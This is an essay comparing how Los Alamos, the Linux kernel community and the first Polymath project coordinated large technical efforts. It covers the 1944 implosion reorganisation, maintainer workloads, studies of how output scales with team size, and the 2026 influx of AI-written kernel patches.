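In 1942 the physicists studying the bomb itself, rather than its materials, worked under separate contracts at nine universities and research institutes. As Hawkins, Truslow and Smith explain in *Manhattan District History* (1961), the official history of Los Alamos, this arrangement seriously hampered even the first measurements and would have made the engineering impossible. The work needed physicists, chemists, metallurgists and engineers at the same time, and they couldn't foresee many of the problems they would have to solve together. The bomb also had to be ready by the time the factories had produced enough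 material for one.

Many of the scientists had already done secret war work, and they strongly opposed compartmentalization inside a laboratory. The Army agreed to let them talk freely with each other in return for tighter restrictions on contact with outsiders. It put the laboratory on a remote mesa behind two fences and read the mail. Feynman recalls that a censor once removed his wife's shopping list from a letter because it looked like a code. Groves also put Oppenheimer in charge of security policy, so that Army officers could not control what the scientists told each other.

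The restrictions on outside contact made planning harder. Only named representatives could exchange information with the Chicago laboratory, and only on approved subjects. During the first summer, Los Alamos received such vague and contradictory estimates of when material would arrive that its leaders said they could not make a schedule. Oppenheimer did not get permission to visit the Oak Ridge plants until November 1943.

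### Four divisions and a colloquium

The laboratory opened in the spring of 1943 and soon had four divisions. According to the Department of Energy's *Basic Research at Los Alamos*, Hans Bethe led theoretical physics, Robert Bacher experimental physics, Joseph Kennedy chemistry and metallurgy, and Navy captain William Parsons ordnance, which meant engineering the weapon. Each division contained several groups with their own leaders.

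The work kept going back and forth among the chemists, physicists and ordnance engineers. The physicists needed samples from the chemists before they could measure anything. The ordnance engineers needed the measurements to plan the weapon, and their plans determined how pure the chemists had to make the material.

A Governing Board made up of Oppenheimer, the division leaders, the main administrators and a few people who dealt with outside organizations managed these connections. The board heard the latest measurements and calculations and used them to set specifications for the engineers and chemists. These specifications were provisional interfaces, which the board revised as the physicists learned more. The board also had to help run a town. For the first eight months it spent perhaps two thirds of its time on matters such as housing and transport, and it even considered a request for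 one pickup truck.

The group leaders met separately in a Coordinating Council, mainly to hear reports. The laboratory also held a weekly colloquium for all staff members, meaning people with a scientific degree or equivalent training. Anyone who went regularly would learn about the problems and progress of the entire laboratory.

Hawkins and colleagues admit that the colloquium was the hardest of these meetings to justify on narrowly technical grounds, and that it seemed the greatest security risk. Speakers sometimes left out numbers to reduce that risk. They defend the colloquium mainly as a way to maintain a sense of common effort and responsibility. Direct conversations between groups probably solved more problems, but people who had attended the colloquium would have had a better idea of whom to talk to.

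### The crisis of 1944

Los Alamos was considering two basic designs. A gun would fire one piece of nuclear material into another, while an implosion would use explosives to press the material together from all sides. The gun was much closer to ordinary artillery, so Parsons's division concentrated on it. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had proposed research on implosion in April 1943 and worked on it with a small group.

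That autumn the mathematician John von Neumann visited and argued that a faster implosion would have great advantages over the gun. On 28 October the Governing Board decided to strengthen the implosion program, but its priority rose slowly because the engineers had organized their work around the gun.

The plutonium gun would work only if the plutonium gave off very few neutrons, because stray neutrons could start the reaction before the two pieces came together. Early samples, made with a particle accelerator, seemed good enough. In the summer of 1944, Emilio Segrè's group measured the first plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge. It contained more of the isotope plutonium-240 and gave off far too many neutrons.

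Two unpromising lines of work had helped the laboratory reach this result. In 1943 the board heard of a French report that another radioactive element gave off neutrons. The report seemed wrong, but it led the laboratory to develop more sensitive neutron counters. Meanwhile, physicists were measuring a uranium compound as a possible bomb material. The compound turned out unsuitable, but the measurements gave them reason to expect plutonium-240 in reactor-made plutonium.

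Hawkins and colleagues consider this perhaps the best illustration of how research and development at Los Alamos depended on each other. A manager who allowed only work with an obvious use might have stopped both projects. But the discovery might not have required either project, since, according to the Department of Energy, the chemist Glenn Seaborg had also warned that reactors would produce plutonium-240.

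On 17 July the project's leaders decided to stop work on the plutonium gun. Removing the plutonium-240 would have required another enormous plant, and there was no time to build one. Without implosion, all the plutonium from Hanford would be useless in the war. Yet Los Alamos had no experimental result that gave good reason to believe a plutonium bomb could be made to work.

The decision also changed the chemists' job. They had spent more than a year learning to purify plutonium to the extreme standard the gun required, had moved into an air-conditioned building to keep out dust, and had nearly succeeded. Implosion could tolerate more impurities, so they no longer needed to meet that standard, and a measurement by another division had made much of their work unnecessary.

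Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within about four weeks. He took implosion away from Parsons's division and split it between two new ones, which had been formed by 14 August.

| Division | Leader | Main work after the reorganization |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon Physics | Robert Bacher | Studying implosions and designing the core |
| Explosives | George Kistiakowsky | Developing, testing and making the explosive charges |
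| Ordnance | William Parsons | The uranium gun, outside manufacture and the final weapon |
| Research | Robert Wilson | Nuclear measurements |
| Theoretical | Hans Bethe | Calculations for the other divisions |
| Chemistry and Metallurgy | Joseph Kennedy | Preparing uranium and plutonium |
| F Division | Enrico Fermi, from September | An experimental reactor and research on a hydrogen bomb |

Los Alamos had originally organized its divisions mostly by profession. Bacher's new division brought together groups from experimental physics and ordnance because they were working on the same problem.

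Oppenheimer could move this quickly partly because implosion had been getting more staff and equipment since the previous autumn. By July 1944 the laboratory had test sites, an almost finished plant for casting explosives, and people who knew how to observe small implosions. Groves's parallel routes to uranium and plutonium are better known, but Los Alamos had also kept a second bomb design in development. It would have been in a much worse position if it had put everyone on the gun design until July.

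### What could run in parallel

Some of the work could go ahead almost independently. Different groups tried to observe test implosions with X-rays, fast photography and magnetic measurements, and a failure in one method did not delay the others. Work continued on the uranium gun, which had become a fairly simple problem. Other groups tested aircraft with dummy bombs or prepared for a full-scale test in the desert, which they had begun to plan in March 1944.

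The core and the explosives were much harder to separate. Bacher's and Kistiakowsky's divisions were studying different parts of the same event, so a discovery in one could upset the other's plans. They shared equipment and sometimes staff. Before Parsons's engineers could simplify a part for manufacture, they had to check with both divisions. Even the molds for the explosives involved theorists, experimenters, machinists and buyers, and the laboratory set up a committee just for molds. Bethe's division assigned its theorists to particular experimental groups, and they attended those groups' meetings to give advice when asked.

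All this required a lot of meetings. In July 1944 Oppenheimer planned to replace the overloaded Governing Board with one board for administration and another for technical questions. The Technical Board couldn't keep up either and eventually stopped meeting. Smaller committees took over its work, including a three-member committee that dealt only with buying detonators.

In March 1945 the six-member Cowpuncher Committee began to "ride herd on" the implosion program. Samuel Allison, a former director of the Chicago laboratory, chaired it, and its members included Bacher, Kistiakowsky and Parsons. The committee scheduled work in the shops, followed experiments and purchases, and issued a report twice a month on the progress of every group involved.

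The laboratory froze the design in April. Until then, a decision in one division could still change what another had to make. The freeze gave every division fixed specifications, so they could do more of the remaining work separately. Because time was short, the laboratory gave up alternatives before it had shown that the chosen design would work.

A rocket group at the California Institute of Technology, which had joined the project in late 1944, continued with a standby implosion program. In the spring of 1945 the group and Los Alamos concluded that they did not properly understand each other's responsibilities and were not exchanging enough information, even though the group did no nuclear physics and its work should have been fairly easy to separate from that of Los Alamos. They set up a liaison office, improved the mail and eventually arranged regular flights.

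### The computing group

The theorists had to calculate how an implosion would behave, because there was too little plutonium to learn by trial and error. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes how they began with about a dozen people using desk calculators. Many were married to laboratory scientists. Mary Frankel, who had degrees in mathematics and psychology, broke each problem into steps and wrote them out on forms, much as Gertrude Blanch had done in New York. The group grew to 25, about half of them from the Women's Army Corps.

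By October 1943 they were struggling with calculations for the gun, and Bethe took the problem to the Governing Board. Dana Mitchell, who ran the laboratory's purchasing, suggested the IBM punched-card machines that astronomers used at Columbia University, where he had worked. Under stricter secrecy, a purchasing officer might never have heard about the problem. But Bethe had seen the Columbia machines too, so he might have thought of them himself.

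By the time the machines arrived in April 1944, the laboratory needed them for implosion. While waiting for them, Feynman and two other physicists, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson, had tested the procedure on the human computers. One person only added, another only multiplied, and they passed the results along on cards. The group worked as fast as the physicists expected the machines to. In a later race, the people and the machines were almost level for two days, until the people got tired.

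The machines needed elaborate instructions for even a small calculation. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) gives the example of averaging two numbers, which took eleven steps on three machines. Operators also had to carry the cards from one machine to the next. Implosion calculations divided the event into many short intervals of time, and each interval took about a dozen separate runs through the machines.

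Naomi Livesay, a mathematician, was the only person at Los Alamos with formal training on this equipment. She planned how to wire the machines for each operation, and trained and supervised about 20 operators, most of them soldiers with technical backgrounds. The human computers still did the parts too complicated for the machines.

At first the soldiers did not know what they were calculating, and Feynman recalled that they completed three problems in nine months. After he got Oppenheimer's permission to tell them about the bomb, they completed nine problems in three months.

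After he told them, the soldiers began to improve the procedure themselves. They had been running one problem at a time, so some machines stood idle while the cards were in others. The soldiers gave each problem cards of a different color, which let them run two or three problems at once, each at a different stage. Computer designers now call this a *pipeline*. It can greatly increase the number of problems finished each month, though it doesn't make any single problem finish sooner.

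Lewis's and Archer's counts agree with Feynman about the later rate but not the earlier one.

| Account | Earlier output | Later output | Increase in monthly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feynman | 3 problems in 9 months | 9 in 3 months | 9 times |
| Lewis (earlier), Archer (later) | 8 in about 9 months, to the end of 1944 | 12 in 4 months, April to July 1945 | about 3.4 times |

Running three problems at once could account for most of a 3.4-fold increase, but other things had also changed. Faster multiplying machines came into use in November 1944. In January 1945 Feynman took over supervision of the calculations from Frankel, who had neglected the work because he was fascinated by the machines and, according to Lewis, did not get on well with the soldiers. The operators had also had months of practice.

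The date of Feynman's talk is uncertain. Archer thinks it was probably in March 1945, just before the fast period, but Lewis describes it right after the first problem, which was finished in 1944. If the soldiers already knew the purpose of their work in the summer of 1944, the talk can't explain why output rose so much the following April.

Still, the talk probably helped. The soldiers didn't need to know about the bomb to think of colored cards, but they now had a good reason to care how quickly the results came out. Nobody gave the human computers the same explanation, so they would make a useful comparison, but their output is hard to measure in the same way because they worked on many different kinds of problem.

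A popular account by Los Alamos National Laboratory attributes the speedup to Feynman's refinement of the process. Lewis and Archer both credit the soldiers with the colored cards, so Feynman seems to have received the credit because he was the most famous person involved.

The calculations helped the laboratory reject the design it had favored until late 1944 and choose one that the theorist Robert Christy had proposed that September. In May 1945 IBM set up another computing center at Columbia to help with a different problem, but the laboratory eventually stopped that work because its theorists could solve the equations faster analytically. Lewis reports that Lillian Hoddeson and her coauthors, in their history *Critical Assembly*, consider the theorists' skill in finding useful approximations a key reason Los Alamos finished so quickly.

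### What Oppenheimer contributed

Neddermeyer proposed the research on implosion, and von Neumann saw that it could do much more than Neddermeyer had proposed. Segrè's measurements then made implosion necessary by showing that a plutonium gun would not work. Oppenheimer's main contributions were instead to recruit people, divide the work among them, divide it again when the gun failed, and make sure that the groups kept talking to each other.

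David Hawkins, who wrote the wartime volume of the official history, gives Oppenheimer a large share of the credit for the laboratory's unity of purpose. Hawkins had been one of his administrators, so he knew the laboratory well but was hardly a neutral judge.

Thorpe and Shapin (2000), in *Who Was J. Robert Oppenheimer?*, collect many similar tributes. Fermi thought Oppenheimer unique among laboratory directors. The physicist Edward Teller, one of the most difficult people Oppenheimer had to manage, called him "probably the best lab director I have ever seen". Thorpe and Shapin warn that this praise came mostly from physicists and that other people at Los Alamos disagreed.

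One explanation for Oppenheimer's influence at Los Alamos is that he had *charismatic authority*, Max Weber's term for authority that comes from a person's exceptional qualities rather than from an office. Los Alamos was part army base, part university and part industrial plant. People disagreed about who could give orders and who could talk to whom, and an organization chart alone could not settle this. Because so many scientists trusted Oppenheimer personally, he could persuade them that an open and fairly equal way of working was right.

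This explanation fits the colloquium well, since someone had to defend it against the Army's usual rules. But many of the scientists had opposed compartmentalization before they arrived, so another director would have faced the same demands. In the Harvard Gazette's *Closer look at father of atomic bomb* (2023), Shapin himself calls Oppenheimer a very unlikely choice and points out that the resources were enormous. The Army supplied most of the punched-card operators and nearly all the staff of the explosives plant, and IBM built special machines for the laboratory. Few university directors could have obtained any of this, however much their colleagues admired them.

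Nobody replaced Oppenheimer during the war, so there is no direct test of how much the laboratory needed him. The implosion program did change leaders, which gives some evidence of how much it depended on them. Neddermeyer, who originated the program and first led it, did not get along with Parsons. Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert, became Parsons's deputy in February 1944 and took over the program in April. Neddermeyer stayed at Los Alamos and sat on the Technical Board, but the program no longer needed him as its leader. It began to produce regular, reliable results that summer. Its staff and facilities were also growing quickly, so Kistiakowsky may deserve only part of the credit.

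Bethe made a similar change among the theorists. In the spring of 1944 he put Teller in charge of the implosion group, but Teller was more interested in the hydrogen bomb. That summer Bethe replaced him with Rudolf Peierls, who had come from Britain in February and had already suggested a calculation method that the division adopted. Neither Hawkins and colleagues nor Lewis mentions any delay as a result.

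Both changes were possible because a capable successor was already at Los Alamos, which supports the view that resources and recruitment mattered a great deal. They also suggest that division leaders did some of the integrating, since Bethe noticed that his group needed a new leader and found one.

The strongest argument for Oppenheimer's own importance is the reorganization of 1944. No division leader had the authority to take people and work away from the other divisions, and a director whom the scientists did not trust might have spent months arguing about the changes. The laboratory needed someone who could make them in a few weeks, but the evidence that only Oppenheimer could have done so comes almost entirely from what his colleagues said about him.

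## The Linux kernel and other open-source software

Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, can't give orders to most of the people who write it, whereas Oppenheimer could reorganize Los Alamos in about four weeks because its staff worked for him. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, the part that shares a computer's processor, memory and devices among its programs. It is *open-source* software, which means anyone may read the code and propose changes. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, an article on the Linux news site LWN, Corbet (2026) counted 227 employers whose staff contributed to the February 2026 release. The largest share of the changes, made by Intel's staff, was only 11 percent.

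Torvalds wrote the first version of the kernel alone in 1991. He followed the general design of Unix, an operating system already about twenty years old, so he did not have to find a new approach. As the project grew, the harder problem was combining the work of thousands of people who mostly never met.

### From author to release

Contributors submit their work as *patches*, which list the lines of code to remove and the lines to add, with a message explaining why. In June 2026, for example, Ian Rogers of Google wrote one that makes it easier to collect live performance data from a Python program.

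The author posts a patch to a public mailing list, where other developers comment and often ask for changes. Then a *maintainer* decides whether to accept it. Each maintainer looks after one *subsystem*, such as networking or memory management, and keeps a separate copy of the whole source code, called a *tree*. A patch recorded in a tree is a *commit*. Namhyung Kim added Rogers's patch to the performance tools tree two weeks after Rogers wrote it. Everyone who passes a patch along is supposed to add a *sign-off*, a line with their name, and somebody soon noticed that Kim's was missing.

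From there the patch goes into *linux-next*, a tree that combines everything the maintainers have collected for the next release. Patches that work separately can fail when combined. For example, one maintainer may change what information a core function needs while another is adding code that calls the function the old way. Linux-next lets them find such conflicts early. On 20 July 2026 it held 7,105 commits affecting 6,767 files (Brown, 2026, *-next status as at v7.2-rc4*).

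Rogers's patch then had to wait about seven weeks for Torvalds, who accepts new features only during the *merge window*, the two weeks or so after each release. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* explains that the main subsystem maintainers ask him to *pull* their trees, which means copying all their new commits into his own tree. On 1 November 2026, according to the Linux kernel Git repository (2026), he merged separate batches for timers, interrupts, clocks and the scheduler, which chooses the program to run next.

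For the next six to ten weeks Torvalds accepts almost only fixes and publishes a test version about once a week. Los Alamos froze its bomb design once, in April 1945, while the kernel developers do something similar every two or three months. A developer who misses one deadline therefore doesn't have to wait long for the next.

Only Torvalds can merge changes into the official kernel, but he doesn't read most of them. Of more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, released in 2011, he chose only 112 himself. Today there are too many for him to read. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) quotes a count of 19,671 commits in the merge window that autumn. If Torvalds had worked eight hours a day for 14 days, he would have had about 20 seconds for each. He mostly trusts the subsystem maintainers, who trust the people below them. The documentation calls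 this a chain of trust, and it rarely has more than two or three links.

Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, had 14,344 changes by 2,141 developers. Corbet's lists of the busiest people show that reviewing and passing on patches is much more concentrated than writing them.

| Version 6.19 | 5 busiest people | 20 busiest people |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all changes written | 8% | 18% |
| Share of sign-offs on other people's changes | 26% | 47% |

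Several maintainers can sign off on the same patch, so the second row does not give exact shares of the patches. Still, 20 people provided nearly half of the sign-offs on work by more than 2,000 people.

### Why the code can be shared out

Much of the kernel consists of *drivers*, each of which operates one kind of hardware. Someone writing a driver for a new network card must understand the card and the kernel functions that the driver calls, but can ignore the thousands of other drivers. Torvalds sometimes accepts a driver for previously unsupported hardware after the merge window has closed, because a driver that leaves the existing code alone can't break anything that used to work.

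This is the kind of division Parnas recommended, but under it, changing an interface that everyone uses takes a lot of work. Corbet (2026) reports in *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* that Kees Cook introduced a new way for kernel code to ask for memory, which meant changing thousands of places that used the old one. Most of the rewriting must have been repetitive, but whoever planned it had to consider the whole kernel at once.

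In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006), Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin compared how well two programs were divided. They recorded which source files called functions in which other files and followed the chains of calls. If file A uses file B, and B uses C, a change to C could affect all three. Their *propagation cost* is the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect.

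They applied it to Linux and to Mozilla, a web browser whose code Netscape had opened to the public in 1998. They chose versions from that year with about 1,700 files each. A change to one file could affect about 17 percent of Mozilla, or roughly 290 files, but only 5 percent of Linux, or roughly 90. Netscape's developers then redesigned Mozilla to make its parts more independent. By December its figure had fallen below 3 percent, or about 40 files, which was lower than Linux's.

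A kernel and a browser do different jobs, so the difference in their structure may have had little to do with how people organized the work. Mozilla's redesign is stronger evidence, because the product stayed the same and its structure changed within months when developers set out to change it. But a program that is easier to divide doesn't necessarily attract people to work on it. Jamie Zawinski, one of Mozilla's founders, resigned in March 1999 and complained that the project still had about a hundred full-time Netscape developers and only about thirty part-time outsiders. Counting calls also misses some connections, because two files may depend on the same unstated assumption without either calling the other.

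### Small cores and large crowds

The Apache web server relied much more heavily on a few programmers than Linux does now. *Two Case Studies of Open Source Software Development* (2002), by Audris Mockus, Roy Fielding and James Herbsleb, found that nearly 400 people had contributed code to Apache, but the 15 most active had made 83 percent of the changes and written 88 percent of the added lines.

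Other kinds of work were less concentrated because they required less knowledge of the code. The same 15 people made about 66 percent of the changes that fixed reported problems, and about 3,000 people reported problems. A user can report that the server crashes on a particular kind of request without knowing how the code works. Fixing the crash requires understanding some of the code, and adding a major feature usually requires understanding more.

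In Linux 6.19 the 15 busiest authors made only about 15 percent of the changes. The Apache figure covers several years and the Linux figure a single ten-week cycle, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. Mockus and colleagues suspected that a core of more than 10 or 15 people could not coordinate informally, and that a larger project would have to split into smaller ones or adopt stricter rules. The kernel has done both. Each of its subsystems may resemble Apache, with a few people who know the code well and many who send an occasional fix.

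Most newcomers never join those small groups. Corbet followed 5,424 developers whose first contribution came between early 2019 and the middle of 2022. Of these, 36 percent contributed to one release and never returned, and just under 20 percent were still contributing in 2025. Maintainers who teach a newcomer how to prepare a patch therefore risk seeing that person leave soon afterward. The teaching may still be worthwhile, since future maintainers have to start as newcomers.

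### Does output grow faster than the team?

If open-source work divides so well, doubling the number of developers might nearly double the output. In *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (2014), Didier Sornette, Thomas Maillart and Giacomo Ghezzi found that it did even better. They compared the number of commits in short periods with the number of developers active in the same periods. Among groups of 5 to a few hundred developers, output grew roughly as

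output ∝ (active developers)^(4/3).

Doubling the number of active developers would then multiply output by 2^(4/3), or about 2.5. The exponent varied widely between projects and was generally smaller in large ones. Sornette and colleagues suggested that contributions trigger each other, as when one person adds a feature, a second fixes it and a third extends it.

Ingo Scholtes, Pavlin Mavrodiev and Frank Schweitzer reached the opposite conclusion in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (2016), finding that output per person fell as teams grew. They studied 58 projects with about 580,000 commits by more than 30,000 developers. They measured output by how much text each commit changed, and counted everyone who had contributed within 295 days as a team member. Output per person tended to fall faster in projects where the number of people editing the same files rose faster, as one would expect if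 coordination was the cause.

The larger study by Gote and colleagues supports Scholtes's conclusion. It found a loss per member equivalent to an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.65.

| Study | Sample | Exponent for total output | Effect of doubling the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sornette and colleagues (2014) | Groups of 5 to a few hundred | About 1.33 | Output × 2.5 |
| Scholtes and colleagues (2016) | 58 projects | Below 1 | Less than × 2 |
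| Gote and colleagues (2022) | 201 projects | About 0.5 to 0.65 | × 1.4 to 1.56 |

Gote and colleagues examined why such studies disagree and attributed much of the disagreement to the choice of productivity measure. In the kernel, for example, counting lines would credit the wrong people. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever* that about a third of the changes in the first test version of Linux 7.3 were definitions for one generation of AMD graphics hardware and the code to support it. Counting commits instead would favor anyone who splits one change into ten small commits.

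The definition of a team matters at least as much. Suppose a project has five permanent developers. In a quiet week, two of them make one commit each. In the week before a release, all five make four commits each. The number of active developers has risen 2.5-fold and output tenfold, from 2 commits to 20, which gives an exponent of about 2.5. The team is the same size, but the deadline made more of its members active and each of them busier.

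Counting everyone from the last 295 days creates the opposite problem. Someone who sent a single patch nine months ago still counts as a member, and large projects attract many such people. Output per member would fall as a project became popular, even if its regular developers worked as fast as before.

So the exponent of 4/3 is not good evidence that adding developers makes everyone more productive. In the studies that count teams over longer periods, larger teams produce more in total but less per member. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show how much of the lower output per member comes from coordination and how much from occasional contributors who never intended to do more.

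### When Torvalds fell behind

In the 1990s contributors emailed patches to Torvalds, who applied the ones he liked by hand. When he was busy he often dropped patches without replying, and the contributors had to guess whether he disliked the change or had never read it. By the autumn of 1998 this had led to bitter arguments on the mailing list. Larry McVoy, a developer who was planning a new source-code management tool, argued that the project had grown too big for one person to handle and that better software could help.

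The complaints came back in January 2002, when Rob Landley proposed appointing a "patch penguin" to collect the small fixes that Torvalds kept losing. Torvalds replied that one assistant would have the same trouble keeping up as he did. He already relied on a few people he trusted, and he thought the project should help existing maintainers or develop new ones.

The following month he began using BitKeeper, McVoy's *distributed version control* system. In such a system, every developer has a full copy of the code and its history. The software can combine two copies automatically unless two developers have changed the same lines, in which case someone has to choose which change to keep. Torvalds could now take hundreds of patches from a maintainer in one step. When the company behind BitKeeper withdrew its free version in 2005, he wrote a replacement called Git, which is now the standard tool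 among programmers.

BitKeeper and Git removed much of the clerical work of merging, but maintainers still had to judge whether each change was a good idea. The tools helped mainly because maintainers were ready to make more of those judgments. Over the next decade, some of those maintainers couldn't keep up either.

### More patches than maintainers

*The kernel maintainer gap* (Edge, 2013) reports figures presented that year by Wolfram Sang, who maintained a small subsystem in his spare time. Sang counted the people who wrote patches and the people who committed them to a tree for versions 3.0 to 3.10, a period of about two years. The number of authors rose by around 200, while the number of committers stayed at around 200. The number of reviewers and testers who were not committers barely grew either.

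Sang then measured how long authors waited for their patches to be merged. Maintainers of Ethernet (wired network) drivers had merged 85 percent of patches within 28 days, while flash-memory maintainers had merged just over half. But an audience member said that many network patches went in without much review. A flash-memory developer later pointed out in the comments that his subsystem's maintainer rewrote the commits before each merge window, which reset their dates and could add about 45 days to the apparent delay. Sang's count of people is therefore more convincing than his comparison of delays.

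It is hard to relieve maintainers by handing over part of their job. Sang liked another developer's description of a maintainer as an architect, programmer, reviewer, committer and caretaker of old code. A reviewer who doesn't know where the subsystem is heading may approve a patch that works today but makes later changes harder. Sang therefore wanted more people who could do the whole job, and he wanted companies to pay them for it.

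Five years later Daniel Vetter, a maintainer of the graphics subsystem, tried to estimate how many active maintainers the kernel had. The official list was no help because some people added their names for one driver and then disappeared, so he counted patches that maintainers had both written and committed. Their share of all patches was declining, which suggested that the number of maintainers was not keeping up with the kernel's growth. He admitted in the LWN discussion *Vetter* (2018), where he posts as blackwood, that this was "a pretty lousy metric" and that he didn't know the reason for the decline. The share would also fall if maintainers spent more time on other people's patches and less on their own.

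Vetter's remedy was *group maintainership*, in which many people can commit to one shared tree. He said the graphics developers had kept their ratio of maintainers steady this way while their code grew. Graphics was the largest contributor to linux-next in July 2026, with 1,307 commits, or 18 percent of the total, so the arrangement evidently works at a large scale. Another developer replied that more maintainers bring more overhead, and that newcomers could share the load simply by becoming experts on particular files. Both could be right, since people who share a tree need to trust each other's judgment and agree on common rules.

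Vetter also objected that maintainers could commit their own patches without a recorded review, while ordinary contributors could not. Maintainers still do this. Corbet's figures imply that only the author had signed off on at least 8 percent of the changes in version 6.19, although someone else may have reviewed them without signing off.

### AI-written patches

The gap between authors and maintainers widened quickly after AI tools made patches easier to write. The table combines figures from Corbet's *Development statistics for 6.17* (2025) and his later articles, from the contractor BayLibre for version 7.2, and from Vaughan-Nichols for version 7.3.

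| Version | Release | Changes | Developers | First-time developers | Changes per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.17 | September 2025 | 13,089 | 2,038 | 298 | 6.4 |
| 6.19 | February 2026 | 14,344 | 2,141 | 333 | 6.7 |
| 7.0 | April 2026 | 14,251 | 2,362 | 489 | 6.0 |
| 7.2 | August 2026 | 16,418 | 2,652 | not given | 6.2 |
| 7.3 | October 2026 | 18,765 | 3,021 | 807 | 6.2 |

In just over a year, the number of developers grew by 48 percent and the number of changes by 43 percent. On these numbers alone, the kernel project seems to have added a thousand developers with hardly any drop in changes per developer.

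In the maintainers' own records, messages about networking have grown faster than accepted changes. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, signed off more of other people's changes in version 6.19 than anyone else. His *netdev development stats for 7.1* (Kicinski, 2026) compares networking in the spring of 2026 with version 6.18, from late 2025. The maintainers had committed only 1.6 percent more changes, but messages on the mailing list had risen by 21 percent, to 318 a day. That is about 13 messages for each accepted change, up from 11. The number of people posting who had never made a commit, or had made their first less than three months earlier, rose from 109 to 168.

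Review also got worse. Only 42.9 percent of networking changes had a review from someone outside the author's company, the lowest share Kicinski had recorded. Authors also posted more versions of each patch before maintainers accepted it.

Kicinski thought that a new AI reviewer called Sashiko was good at finding bugs, but most of the bugs it found were in old code unrelated to the patch. It also reported possible problems with low confidence. Maintainers were spending around half their time trying to disprove AI reviews. Newcomers read the reviews as soon as they appeared and often changed their patches to follow bad advice. Usually the same maintainer still had to decide which warnings mattered.

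Kicinski has tried to make contributors do some of the reviewing. He scores companies roughly by how many patches their staff review minus how many they post, and a negative score can delay their patches by up to two days. That encourages companies to let their staff review other people's work, which Sang had asked for in 2013.

By the autumn Kicinski described the networking maintainers as "completely overwhelmed". He estimated that a third to a half of the 648 networking patches for the next release looked like low-priority fixes and cleanups written with AI. The maintainers were already using several leading AI models in their reviews. One memory-management reviewer gave up the job because of the time lost on poor AI patches, according to *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* in Tom's Hardware.

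Large releases can have causes other than AI. In March, when one batch of networking fixes was almost twice the usual size, Kicinski (2026), in *Networking for v7.0-rc3*, suspected AI tools but found that the data did not clearly support this. Rudra (2026), in *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*, gives another possible reason for the size of 7.4, which is that developers expected it to receive long-term support and so had more reason to get their work in.

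The kernel's own records don't reliably show how often contributors used coding tools. Contributors were supposed to add an "Assisted-by" line if they used one. Only 31 commits in version 7.0 had the line, and the first test version of 7.2 had 706, about 5 percent of the total, according to a July 2026 message in the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants*. People were widely ignoring the rule, according to the same message. The project dropped it in October (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*), so future counts will be even less reliable.

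Some of the AI patches are useful. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that one subsystem received more AI-written fixes than bug reports, and a maintainer can do more with a fix than with a report. Version 7.3 also came out on schedule, but Torvalds releases the kernel by the calendar, so a shortage of maintainers is more likely to cause shallower reviews or longer waits than a late release. The workload eventually affected Torvalds as well. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that he left some code out of the first test version of 7.4 because he was busy and that version was already the largest ever. He merged the code a week later and thought the worst might be over.

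### Replacing Torvalds

Torvalds has been away from the kernel at an important stage once, in September 2018, when he took a break to work on how he treated other developers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who looked after the fixes for kernels already released, took over. He published version 4.19 on 22 October and then handed the official tree back to Torvalds.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Linux kernel project continuity* cites Kroah-Hartman's completion of the 4.19 release in Torvalds's absence as proof that other people can do Torvalds's job. The proof is fairly weak, because Torvalds had already merged the new features in August and was back in time for the next merge window. Kroah-Hartman had about five weeks of bug fixes to manage and had to make few decisions about the kernel's direction. The episode does show that the maintainers would send their work to someone else without arguing about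 who was in charge, at least when Torvalds had chosen the substitute.

The project had no written procedure for permanently losing Linus Torvalds until January 2026, when Dan Williams of Intel proposed one that he called "a plan for a plan" (Williams 2026, *Documentation*). It doesn't name a successor. If the people who run the official tree can no longer do so, the organizer of the latest Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of leading developers, must start a discussion among its participants within 72 hours. Within two weeks, the participants must tell everyone else what will happen next. In the meantime, more than 100 maintainers could keep collecting patches in their own trees for some time, even without an official place to send them.

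A less famous departure provides better evidence because it was permanent. Stephen Rothwell, who had run linux-next since 2008, announced in December 2025 that he was giving up the job (Rothwell 2025, *linux-next*), and Mark Brown took over. The work is demanding because it involves combining hundreds of trees and resolving their conflicts. The following July, Brown reported that things were "ticking along fairly smoothly" and that no tree was stuck at an old version. This is his own assessment, but other maintainers use linux-next all the time and would have noticed a serious failure.

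Brown, who succeeded Rothwell, had provided 7.2 percent of the sign-offs on other people's changes in version 6.19, second only to Kicinski. Brown's experience allowed the project to replace Rothwell quickly, but the new job added to an already heavy workload.

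## The first Polymath project and the ones that stalled

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who had won the Fields Medal, proposed to work on a mathematical problem in the comments on his blog and let anybody join in. This became the first *Polymath* project. Work on Linux splits into parts, so someone can write a driver while knowing little about the rest of the kernel. Gowers asked whether a crowd could also solve a problem that "does not naturally split up into a vast number of subtasks". Mathematicians usually tackled such problems alone or with one or two colleagues.

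Nielsen quotes the proposal at length in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* Gowers thought a crowd might help in two ways. Finding the right idea sometimes takes luck, and more people have more chances to be lucky. People also know different things, so one of them might see at once that a proposed lemma is false when another would need weeks to find out. The first benefit would exist even if people worked without communicating, but the second depends on their telling each other what they are trying.

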